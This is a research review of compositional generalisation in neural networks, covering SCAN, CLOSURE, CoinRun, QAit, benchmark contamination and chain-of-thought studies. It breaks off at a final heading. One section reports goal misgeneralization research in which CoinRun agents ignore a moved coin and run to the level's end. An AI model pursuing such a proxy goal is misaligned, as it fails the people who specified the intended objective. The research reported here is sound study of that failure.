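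The difference between colour and material makes sense because shape was a clue to colour in the training pictures, but not to material. Knowing that an object is a cube rules out four of the eight colours in those pictures, so a model can use shape to improve its guesses about colour. After the swap, this clue always points to the wrong colours. The drop in accuracy therefore comes at least partly from relying on a clue that worked in training, and does not show that the model would be unable to recognise a red cube under other conditions.

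*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) changes the questions and keeps the pictures as they were, whereas CoGenT changes the pictures. CLEVR questions can identify an object by its position, as in "the cube left of the ball", or by a property it shares with another object, as in "the cube that is the same size as the ball". The templates allow shared-property phrases only in certain places. For example, a question may ask for the colour of such a cube, but never whether its colour matches that of a third object. *CLOSURE* has seven tests that put these phrases in new places, with 3,600 questions in each.

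They tested several models trained on ordinary CLEVR questions. FiLM and MAC are networks that produce an answer directly from the question and picture. NS-VQA translates the question into a small program, which ordinary software runs on a description of the scene. Reported accuracy on CLEVR was 97.7% for FiLM and 99.8% for NS-VQA.

| Where the shared-property phrase appears | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
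|---|---|---|---|
| With a position phrase inside it | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Inside a position phrase | 62% | 77% | 97% |
| In a comparison of two objects | 66% | 65% | 96% |
| In a comparison that also has a position phrase | 66% | 66% | 95% |
| After "or" | 34% | 75% | 70% |
| After "or", with a position phrase before it | 35% | 70% | 50% |
| Joined to a position phrase by "and" | 41% | 64% | 33% |

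The questions in the first four rows have yes-or-no answers. If those answers are balanced, a model could get about half of them right by guessing, so scores of 62% to 66% are only about 12 to 16 points above chance. The results for "and" and "or" varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points for NS-VQA in the fifth row.

NS-VQA's errors arose in translating questions into programs, a task much like SCAN. Bahdanau and colleagues also gave correct programs to networks made of separate modules, one for each step. An existing design scored only 45% on the fifth test, even though new combinations only required connecting its modules in a new order. Its modules probably produced complex outputs that the next module could not always use when the order was unfamiliar. A new design with simpler outputs scored 91.5%.

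Bahdanau and colleagues raised scores considerably by adding 36 questions from each test to the CLEVR training data and repeating them many times. When they also supplied the correct programs for these questions, NS-VQA reached nearly 100% on all seven tests. MAC rose from 64% to 93% on the "and" questions but only from 65% to 81% on the simpler comparisons. The models had learned most of the necessary skills from CLEVR and needed only a few examples of how to combine them.

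### Videos of falling objects

The same pattern appears when a model has to predict what happens next. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video generators on simulated scenes of flat objects moving, falling and colliding. The models had to produce the rest of each video from its first frame or frames.

To test models on new combinations, Kang and colleagues used scenes that each contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and fixed balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. They withheld ten for the test and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination. People then judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

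| Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set already included every pair of object types, but the model trained on them still produced mostly abnormal videos for new groups of four. All three models had failure rates of 2% or 3% on familiar combinations, so testing only on those would have shown hardly any difference between them.

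Kang and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of videos. That is plausible, but the largest training set also had ten times as many videos as the smallest, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos in 24% of the new cases.

Other experiments in the same simulated world tested which properties a model could recombine. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that received the opening frames of a blue ball turned it into a square, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. The models handled new combinations of size and speed much better. As with CoGenT, colour had perfectly predicted shape during training, and the model relied on it even though the opening frames showed the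 actual shape.

More data did not help when speeds or sizes fell outside the range in the training videos. For a ball moving at constant speed, Kang and colleagues' largest model trained on all three types of simple motion had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range and 0.427 outside it. Measurement alone accounted for 0.010. This differs from testing a new combination of familiar objects, such as a jar next to a bar and two balls, because the speeds or sizes themselves never occurred in training.

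The models in these experiments had at most 456 million parameters and learned only from simulated videos, so the figures do not describe commercial video generators. But *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models also reproduce regularities such as objects falling downwards without enforcing physical laws. *K2V* (November 2026) addresses this weakness and improves results by giving the physics to a separate model, so the video generator only has to fill in the motion between key frames.

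### When more verbs remove the failure

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that a score of 1.2% does not mean recurrent networks cannot learn rules. In the original "jump" split, networks can learn how such verbs combine with the rest of the language from only three other verbs, "walk", "run" and "look". Patel and colleagues added more verbs that follow the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap", and discarded some of the original examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only by itself in training, and the test was unchanged.

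Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until both LSTMs and transformers were nearly perfect. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after training on only about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number. The internal vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which fits Lake and Baroni's explanation of the original failure.

With only three verbs, a network can learn what to do with each one separately. This presumably becomes harder with more verbs, and a rule that covers all of them becomes more useful. The extra verbs helped only if the network saw them in enough different commands. The models struggled to generalise from a training set in which 10% of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, 30% had ten each, and 60% had only one.

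Patel and colleagues also trained a transformer first on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. The model did very poorly on "jump" when the second stage updated the whole network, but was nearly perfect when it updated only the layers that represent individual words and actions. So the network could already apply the rule to a new verb, and further training of the whole network on the narrow original data destroyed this ability.

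The original result is still informative. A person would not need dozens of verbs to understand "jump twice", and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that standard networks have a weaker tendency to learn such rules than networks designed to do so. But the 1.2% applies to a particular network trained on a particular set of examples. A researcher would at least have to vary the training set too before claiming that a type of network cannot generalise.

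The same caution may apply to "around right". SCAN has only two directions, so a network that has to extend "around" to "right" must learn how "around" works from "left" alone. Patel and colleagues added verbs rather than directions, so their result does not show whether more directions would help.

### A simple method that works on SCAN

High scores should also be read with caution. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Jump to better conclusions* that a model can handle much of SCAN by translating the command one piece at a time. It needs to remember what it has already written only to count repetitions.

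To test this, they removed the connection that feeds a network its own previous output. The simplified networks still scored 100% on the random split. On the "turn left" test of generalisation, one of them scored 91% despite having less information than the complete version, which scored 59%.

Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task. In their dataset NACS, the model receives the actions and must write a command that would produce them. Four left turns, for example, could come from "turn around left" or from "turn opposite left twice". Once the model has written "turn around left", it must keep track of this to avoid describing the same turns again. The simplified networks scored 51% and 61% on a random split of NACS, while the complete ones scored 99.8%.

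| Network | SCAN, random | SCAN, "turn left" | SCAN, "jump" | NACS, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, complete | 100% | 59% | 12.5% | 99.8% |
| GRU, simplified | 100% | 91% | 0.7% | 51% |
| Simple recurrent network, complete | 100% | 81% | 1.9% | 99.8% |
| Simple recurrent network, simplified | 100% | 92% | 2.7% | 61% |

(A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.)

These results show that a high score on SCAN, even on a withheld-combination split, may not carry over to a task with other demands. They are less convincing as evidence that the simplified networks bypassed the task, because SCAN's own rules build the answer phrase by phrase, so translating phrase by phrase is what the task requires. Translating this way also did not solve the "jump" split by itself, although with eight longer "jump" commands in training the simplified networks reached 99%, compared with 88% and 89%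 for the complete ones. Bastings and colleagues also tried a simplified GRU on translation between English and French, where it lost only about two points on a 100-point quality scale.

Experiments by Bastings and colleagues also show how much the training procedure matters. They raised the best "jump" score from 1.2% to 12.5% by stopping training at a better time and making other changes. Lake and Baroni had trained a translation network on the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented adjective, and found that it correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". Bastings and colleagues got 71% right when translating from English to French.

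### Training a network to learn new words

Many researchers responded to SCAN by designing special networks or training methods. According to *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), several of these had solved the "jump" and "around right" splits, while conventional networks still had difficulty.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but changed its training. Ordinary training gives a word like "walk" one fixed meaning, whereas in their method, meta-learning for compositionality, each exercise has its own small language. The network receives a few example instructions with their answers, then a new instruction that combines the same words differently. Because the rules change with each exercise, memorising word meanings does not help, and the network has to learn to work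 out meanings from the examples and combine them.

Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people, who studied 14 instructions in an invented language and then responded to ten new ones. People gave the expected answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers at random. When they instead took the most probable answer from the network's best training run, it was always the expected one. The 82.4% is close to the human score partly because they trained the network to make human-like errors.

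The network's error rate on SCAN's "jump" split was below 1%. Lake and Baroni made new exercises by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean walking in one exercise and looking in another. To do this, they had to specify which words are interchangeable. An ordinary network trained on the original split never gets this information, and its main problem was failing to treat "jump" like "run". The result therefore shows that a standard transformer can combine new words systematically after suitable practice, but not that it would discover the word types by itself. Lake and Baroni focused on new words and word combinations rather than new sentence structures.

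*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result on a smaller task. After training on many related tasks, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples.

### The splits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these tests. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) is another attempt to improve scores on "jump" and "around right". *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why a specialised method from 2019 succeeds on "jump". *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that process both pictures and text, presents CoGenT as a controlled test of new combinations.

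However, "jump" no longer separates the best methods. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) introduced MIRAGE, a model trained on randomly generated grammars rather than on SCAN. It scored 99.6% on the whole dataset and nearly 100% on every split, including longer sequences, though it used a library of SCAN's patterns when answering. In the same experiments, transformers trained directly on SCAN solved the random split but still failed on longer sequences and new sentence patterns.

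Success on one withheld combination is also weak evidence of success on harder ones. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compares the older "jump" and "around right" splits with "maximum compound divergence" splits, which keep individual words about equally common in training and test but make their combinations as different as possible. GECA, the fragment-swapping method that Ruis and colleagues tried on gSCAN, scored 82% on the older splits but less than 52% on the maximum compound divergence splits.

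Models also struggle with lengths they weren't trained on. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model for correct answers worked better on SCAN's length split than training it to imitate them, but with both methods accuracy fell once the answers were longer than 26 actions. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), models did very well on new logical proofs of the lengths they had trained on but had much more trouble with other lengths.

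## How many simulated worlds must a model train on before it copes with a new one?

A withheld-combination split changes which worlds a model trains on. Researchers can instead change only the number of training worlds, keep drawing the test worlds from the same generator, and plot test score against that number. Many of these experiments train an agent to play games by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, and the training procedure makes the ones that lead to rewards more likely.

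### Levels from random seeds

In procedural generation, a program rather than a designer lays out each level of a game. A random seed fully determines the level, and changing the seed normally produces a new one.

For years, researchers tested most agents in the same environment used for training, such as a single Atari game, according to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Language researchers had at least required the training and test data to differ.

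*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games. In one experiment, the levels came in a fixed order, so an agent always began on the same first level and went on to the same second level if it succeeded. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the researchers then picked levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

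### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, which later became the first game in Procgen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. It dies if it touches an obstacle. A seed determines how many sections each level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion.

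The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and trained one more agent on a new level at every attempt. All trained for the same number of steps. The table shows the share of levels solved by a simple network from earlier Atari research and by a deeper one.

| Levels in training | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
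|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| A new one every time | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The agent that got a new level every time went through about two million of them. An agent with only 100 levels would have played each one roughly 20,000 times, giving it plenty of chances to memorise them. Its 67% on new levels is also less impressive than it looks. For Procgen's version of the game, the researchers measured a trivial baseline by training an agent with a blanked-out screen, and it collected the coin about half the time.

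After training on 4,000 levels, the deeper network scored almost as well on new levels as on its training levels, while the simple network still scored slightly worse on new levels after training on 16,000. Both played the same game, so the number of worlds an agent needs depends on its network as well as on the generator. The training method matters too. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues raised scores on new levels by covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, and raised them more by occasionally forcing the agent to take a random action.

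The number varies by game. In a maze game, the deeper network with an added memory solved 99% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones, and closing that gap took about 64,000 training mazes. Across Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to cope with new ones.

An agent can score about as well on new levels as on its training levels and still play far from perfectly. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 points on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored about 16 on both, and a nearly perfect agent scores about 20. Adding levels therefore kept improving the agents long after the gap between the two scores had nearly closed. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large set includes levels ranging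 from easy to hard, so skills learned on some levels help with others.

### What a curve can show

A learner that could only recall whole worlds would answer correctly in any world it had trained on and guess in the rest. If there were 1,000 equally likely worlds and guessing worked half the time, the formula for exact repeats gives this learner a score of 55% with 100 training worlds, 70% with 500, 82% with 1,000 and 98% with 3,000. A learner that had learned a general rule from the first 100 worlds would score close to 100% from then on. A test score therefore suggests recall if it rises only as the training set comes to include nearly every possible world, and a general rule if it levels off early at a high value.

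The deeper network's curve in CoinRun is clearly of the second kind. Only about one new level in a million would repeat one of the 4,000 training levels, so recalling whole levels would have added almost nothing to the network's score.

The rule may still be modest, because an early plateau rules out recall of whole worlds but not the reuse of familiar pieces. CoinRun builds its levels from the same kinds of platforms, crates and obstacles, so 4,000 levels contain many examples of each. Similarly, bAbI's first task tests models on stories that are nearly all new but made almost entirely of familiar sentences.

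A late rise in the curve is also ambiguous, because some rules take many examples to learn. The maze curve rose slowly, yet even 64,000 mazes must be a tiny fraction of those the generator can produce, since the largest mazes are 25 cells wide.

### When more worlds close the gap from above

In CoinRun the gap closed mainly because scores on new levels rose, but in QAit it closed because scores on the training worlds fell. QAit, introduced in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019), places an agent in a text game set in a house and gives it a question to answer. The agent types commands such as "open fridge" for up to 80 steps and then answers. It may have to say where an object is, whether it exists, or whether it has some property, as in "Is ghargh edible?" The made-up names prevent an agent from learning that apples are always edible.

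The generator varies which objects exist, where they are and what they are called, and can produce more than 10^40 games even with a fixed map of six rooms. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on 1 to 500 games or on an unlimited supply, then tested them on 500 new games. The table shows one standard method's accuracy on the fixed map, with accuracy on training games before the slash and on new games after it.

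| Games in training | Where is it? | Does it exist? | Does it have this property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% / 12% | 100% / 63% | 100% / 50% |
| 10 | 65% / 18% | 82% / 57% | 100% / 52% |
| 100 | 50% / 19% | 76% / 61% | 84% / 50% |
| 500 | 43% / 22% | 74% / 67% | 70% / 53% |
| Unlimited | 30% / 22% | 75% / 66% | 56% / 51% |
| Random guessing | 3% | 50% | 50% |

On property questions, the accuracy gap between training games and new games shrank from 50 points to 5, but accuracy on new games never rose meaningfully above guessing. A researcher who reported only the gap could have mistaken the change for progress. The human players answered every question on this map correctly.

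Yuan and colleagues also recorded whether the agents had collected enough information to answer. For example, an agent can find out whether ghargh is edible by picking it up and trying to eat it. Agents trained on one game answered all of its property questions correctly because they had memorised the answers. They averaged only about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for collecting the necessary evidence.

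The agents struggled with the location questions because they seldom found the object. After training on unlimited games, they answered correctly every time they had come across it, but they came across it in only 22% of new games. Answering was easy to learn when the information was available. An ordinary reading model, given a transcript containing everything it needed, answered between 86% and 93% of each type of question correctly. The unlimited supply of games probably helped so little because an agent that seldom finds the evidence has little to learn from in any game.

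### A grid world written out as text

*A Data Source for Reasoning Embodied Agents* (Lanchantin, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that gives the model a complete description of the scene, so the model doesn't need to search. The world is a grid of 15 × 15 × 15 cells where an agent, a player and several named animals move among structures and holes. The generator uses templates to turn its record of the world into sentences such as "wilson is at location (0,7,9)" and "wilson has property rabbit". It also uses templates to write questions about properties ("what is the color of bob?"), changes between two moments ("which object moved the farthest?") and geometry ("what is closest to the cow?").

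Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and one million examples. For most sets of questions, the models needed at least 100,000 examples to do reasonably well. The table compares models on a mixture of all the questions. Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
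| GPT-2 small, random starting values | 0.361 | 1.912 | 47.1% |
| GPT-2 small, pretrained | 0.015 | 0.710 | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, pretrained | 0.012 | 0.635 | 13.8% |
| Transformer that reads the database directly | 0.230 | 0.921 | 19.7% |

Pretraining on ordinary text cut GPT-2 small's error by more than two thirds compared with the same network without pretraining. It helped most when there were few training examples. Pretraining can therefore partly replace training worlds, so a curve measured on a network without it is a poor guide to how many worlds a pretrained one needs.

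Every model had a far lower loss on the training examples than on new ones. For the pretrained GPT-2 small, the test loss was 47 times the training loss. The models were trained on 50 million examples, counting repeats, so even in a set of one million, each example came up about 50 times. This was probably enough for the models to memorize many individual answers. They had also learned something more general, since the pretrained model answered 85% of the new questions correctly and, given the size of this world, could have seen hardly any of the scenes before.

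### Why a large generator is hard to exhaust

One published scene has six characters: the agent, the player and four animals. If each could stand only on a flat floor of 15 × 15 squares, there would be 225^6, or about 1.3 × 10^14, ways to place them. One million training examples would include less than one hundred-millionth of them. The true number of configurations is much larger, because names, colours, structures and gaze directions also vary, and most questions involve a second moment in time.

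A seventh character would add a few sentences to the description but multiply the number of arrangements by 225. Each independent choice in a generator multiplies the possibilities in this way, whereas every training example takes the same effort to produce and learn from. This is why Lanchantin and colleagues can call their task trivial to make harder by adding objects and properties, enlarging the world or lengthening the episodes.

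However, most of those arrangements don't affect the answer to a question about Bob's colour, which depends on one sentence. The pretrained GPT-2 reached almost zero test loss on the property questions. Questions about geometry depend on the positions of several characters at once, so far more of the variation matters, and both types of model did worse on them. The number of configurations that change the answer is a better guide to difficulty than the total. A model that can swap equivalent pieces needs less training than even that number suggests, as Chang and colleagues showed with random tables.

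### The same network in different environments

The number of training worlds also doesn't capture what an agent experiences in each one. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) kept the network essentially the same and varied its surroundings, using a simulated 3D room and a flat grid.

One experiment varied the number of objects. The agent learned to obey commands such as "find a box" for every object, but learned the negative version, finding something that is not a box, for only some of them. The test used negative commands about the rest. The room always held two objects, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

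| Objects in negative commands during training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negative commands |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six objects, the agent did worse than guessing because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. That interpretation works throughout training but fails in the test. With 100 objects, a general meaning of "not" is easier to learn than such long lists. This resembles the effect of extra verbs on SCAN's "jump" split. But 78% is well short of a reliable rule, and performance on the training commands fell as the number of objects grew.

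The researchers also gave agents the same task in different surroundings. In the putting task, the agent learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. It then had to put the other seven there. In the colour and shape task, it had to find an object such as a red ball after training on other combinations of colours and shapes.

| Task | What the model sees | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
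|---|---|---|---|
| Putting | Flat grid, whole room from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting | Flat grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting | 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |
| Colour and shape | Flat grid | 99% | 91% |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 98% | 97% |
| Colour and shape, separate experiment | One still image of a 3D room | 95% | 80% |
| Colour and shape, separate experiment | 3D room, moving agent | 100% | 100% |

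Centring the view on the agent accounts for most of the difference between the grid and the 3D room in the putting task. The fixed viewpoint helps because an object to the agent's left always appears on the left of the picture, wherever the two are in the room, so the agent does not have to learn the same movement separately for each position. A centred view also hides part of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more, but this does not explain the benefit, because accuracy was 64% when Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view until the whole room was always visible.

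The last two rows compare an agent that walked up to objects with a model that chose between "left" and "right" from the first image alone. The moving agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which gave it many more pictures from the same set of instructions. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the still-image model also did worse in training, perhaps because the objects were far away. Each condition had only five agents, and the difference between the grid and the 3D room on colours and shapes was too small to be statistically reliable.

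Variety within a world can therefore reduce the number of worlds needed, if the variety is useful. In Dyna-bAbI, too, a small but varied training set helped T5 more than a large repetitive one.

### Every level comes from the same generator

In all of these curves, the new worlds come from the same generator as the training worlds, so they don't test anything the generator never varies. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every level. An agent could train on all 4.3 billion levels and still have no evidence of which goal its designers meant.

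In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin to random places after training. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports results for an agent trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the gap. The agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better.

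A little variety of the right kind can make a large difference, but some tasks need more. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

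Such gaps are hard to notice because the seed controls everything about a level at once. Kirk and colleagues point out that in a purely procedural game, researchers can meaningfully vary only the number of training levels. If they train agents on nearly all seeds and hold back a few for the test, a high score shows little more than that the agents did not memorise individual levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that still fill in most details at random but let researchers set chosen features directly, such as the position of the coin. Researchers can then decide which features, or combinations of features, an agent first meets in the test.

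## Does the problem persist in large language models?

Most of the networks described so far learned from a dataset that researchers had made themselves, so anyone could compare it with the test. A large language model first trains on an enormous amount of text from the web and other sources. Most developers keep that text private, so outsiders can seldom measure how much of a test it covers. The bAbI stories and the code that generates them have been public for about a decade, so a model may have trained on the templates and the rules of the simulated world as well as the test questions.

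Some researchers work around this by searching the training data of the few models whose developers publish it. Others train models on data they control.

### Copies and near-copies in an open training set

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for exact copies and semantic duplicates of questions from four benchmarks. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from the test question but teaches a model how to solve it. A program compared each question with about 260 gigabytes of text, including 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. For the two programming benchmarks, a language model then judged the closest matches.

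| Benchmark | What it contains | What the search found in training |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test |
| MBPP | short programming problems | semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | competition programming problems | semantic duplicates of 76% of the problems |
| MuSR | reasoning questions about stories | no duplicates |

The Olmo team had tried to remove test questions from the data, and has since corrected the ZebraLogic error. Developers usually filter by searching for shared runs of words or characters, which semantic duplicates may lack. None of the filters Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own. Combined, the filters removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

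The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. A problem counted as duplicated if the judge accepted even one of its 100 closest matches in any of five datasets, so even a low false-positive rate could inflate the total. A second, stronger judge did recheck the matches, however. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far too many for false positives to explain.

A model can fail a puzzle even when its training data contains a copy of it. Olmo 3 scored 37% on ZebraLogic before Spiesberger and colleagues trained it further. Even if all its correct answers were on copied puzzles, it solved at most about three quarters of them.

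### What duplicates do to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3, training the finished model further on a small dataset. This dataset contained copies or semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, with worked solutions written by a stronger model. They tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Training material | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
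|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66% | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic: none | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
| MBPP: none | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

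(The scores without extra training are for the whole benchmark.)

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR. The model cannot have memorised answers to questions it had not seen, so it must have learned something that MuSR questions have in common. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain did not extend to the related benchmark. Networks trained on a single generator had often shown the same pattern.

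The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker than the evidence that there was a gain. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, and that benchmark may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on the benchmark related to MBPP by 12 points, so the model had learned something more general about programming. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help at all.

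In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples. They chose this amount to match the rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

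Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect with real programs. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the outputs of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, which contains several programs for the same function. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs for the tested functions, but hardly at all for functions absent from the training set. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply connecting names with outputs. The programs differed in other ways that the researchers could not control, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that shared functions explain the whole gain.

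### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. An exercise applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

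| Test | Correct intermediate steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Move twice, after training on the other three combinations | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace twice, after training on the other three combinations | 100% | 0.01% |
| Both operations, in the opposite order from training | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model carried out the first move correctly and then gave the wrong answer. In its training data, a first move was always followed by a replacement, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model copied the most similar sequence it had seen. In the last row, the model also followed the familiar order, but the two operations give the same result in either order, so every answer was correct. Checking only the answers would have shown a perfect score on a new combination. When the researchers used a pair of operations whose order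 matters, accuracy fell to zero.

The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, which is a much broader claim than their result supports. Two operations give only four combinations, so a model trained on three of them has little reason to learn each operation separately. Pruthi and colleagues used six operations, and their models that wrote out intermediate steps were nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that transformers generalise on multi-step tasks when their training data includes chains of thought.

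Pruthi and colleagues found that this success depended on where operations appeared. Accuracy fell steadily as positions in the test diverged from those in training, even for models that wrote out their steps. With random letter substitutions, these models handled changes in how often two operations occurred next to each other well, except in extreme cases such as a pair entirely missing from training, which Zhao and colleagues had tested.

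Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it does not show that models must fail on new combinations. Suppose that the penalty for an error is never more than B. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

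This sets an upper limit on the test error. If all the test combinations are new, Δ is 1 and the limit is above 2B, but the error can never exceed B. The theorem then allows any result from complete failure to perfect generalisation, so only the experiments can show which occurs.

### Do such results apply to large models?

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that experiments on a model with about 600,000 parameters provide little evidence about large reasoning models. Goedecke regards the letter exercises as computation rather than reasoning, because the model only has to follow a fixed procedure. Large reasoning models choose between approaches, notice mistakes and change direction, often after writing a word such as "wait". Goedecke also complains that the paper makes claims about real reasoning without testing people, who rely on familiar patterns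 too and make mistakes outside their own field.

The failures persist in larger models, so small size alone does not explain them. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models trained from scratch with up to three billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the exercises, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations, but on new ones Llama 3 scored 8.5% and Qwen3 scored 0.01%. After training on exercises with two operations, both models scored 0% on exercises with only one.

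But this last failure suggests that narrow fine-tuning was part of the problem, since a model that can apply two operations correctly has evidently learned to apply the first. Patel and colleagues had seen something similar on SCAN, where further training on a narrow dataset destroyed a network's ability to use a new verb in familiar ways. The fine-tuned models' results may therefore reflect the narrow dataset rather than what a large model could do if someone explained the operations to it in English.

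The lack of a human comparison matters less for this test, because a person who knows how to move the first letter of a word to the end can presumably do it twice. Goedecke's point about computation is stronger, and it applies equally to many bAbI tasks, which a short program can solve.

The failures were also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the missing combination when the researchers added examples of it amounting to about 0.015% of the data. Similarly, in the CLOSURE experiments, 36 examples of each new type of question raised scores considerably. A developer who trains on vast, varied text may include such examples without meaning to.

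### Training on generated puzzles and environments

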